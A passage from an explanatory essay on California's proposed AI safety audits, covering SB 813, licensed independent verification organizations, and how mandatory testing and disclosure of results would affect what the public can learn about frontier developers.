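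The companies that supported SB 813 may also sincerely want outside checks. Their support is weak evidence of this, because a company that wanted only the legal benefit would have supported the bill too. OpenAI's preference for a federal requirement is slightly stronger evidence, since a requirement would bind it. But a single federal rule might replace stricter state ones, which would suit any large developer.

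### If every developer had to be audited

California may soon consider requiring audits. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that the state wrote with four outside experts. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning IVOs to companies, which would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient one.

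These are only proposals. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has had legislation drafted and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December. Anthropic said it was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on independent evaluation, but did not endorse a requirement in that statement.

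The experts would also add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. That makes sense only if audits are compulsory, because a surcharge on voluntary ones would discourage companies from getting the audits the state wants.

If every developer had to be audited, an audit would no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The accord will have a small effect of this kind in January. If all six companies meet the deadline, Anthropic and xAI will both be able to announce that they have an external auditor.

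The results could still distinguish the companies, and better than they do now. On the strict test from the earlier example, a reader could be 82% confident in a company that published a pass and 11% confident in one that published a failure. If every company took the test but published only that it had done so, the reader's confidence would stay at the initial 50%.

SB 813 gives legal weight to the fact that an audit took place, regardless of how well the company did. This may not matter much in court, where the other side's lawyers can usually demand the report, but customers and the public can't.

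Publishing only a pass or fail may not be enough. A regulator that fails a leading developer might have to take a product away from hundreds of millions of users, so it will be under pressure to set a standard that all the leading developers can meet. If they all pass, readers need more detail. A report could show, for example, that one company fixed both of its serious faults within ten days, while another left five of its fourteen open.

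A company could still stand out by accepting more scrutiny than the law required, for example by giving testers the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. Such access would be riskier for a careless company than a standard audit.

Mandatory testing can make faults harder to find, because a company that is forced to let testers in may answer only the questions they ask. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more data when they asked, but a company whose lawyers were worried about its licence to operate might not have. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting companies keep private red-teaming separate from compliance audits.

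The rules would also need to make clear who is covered. New York City's hiring law shows the problem with letting each company decide this for itself. A rule for frontier developers should be easier to draft, because there are few of them and SB 53 already defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. A developer could still dispute its computing figure, but an auditor with access to its records could check it.
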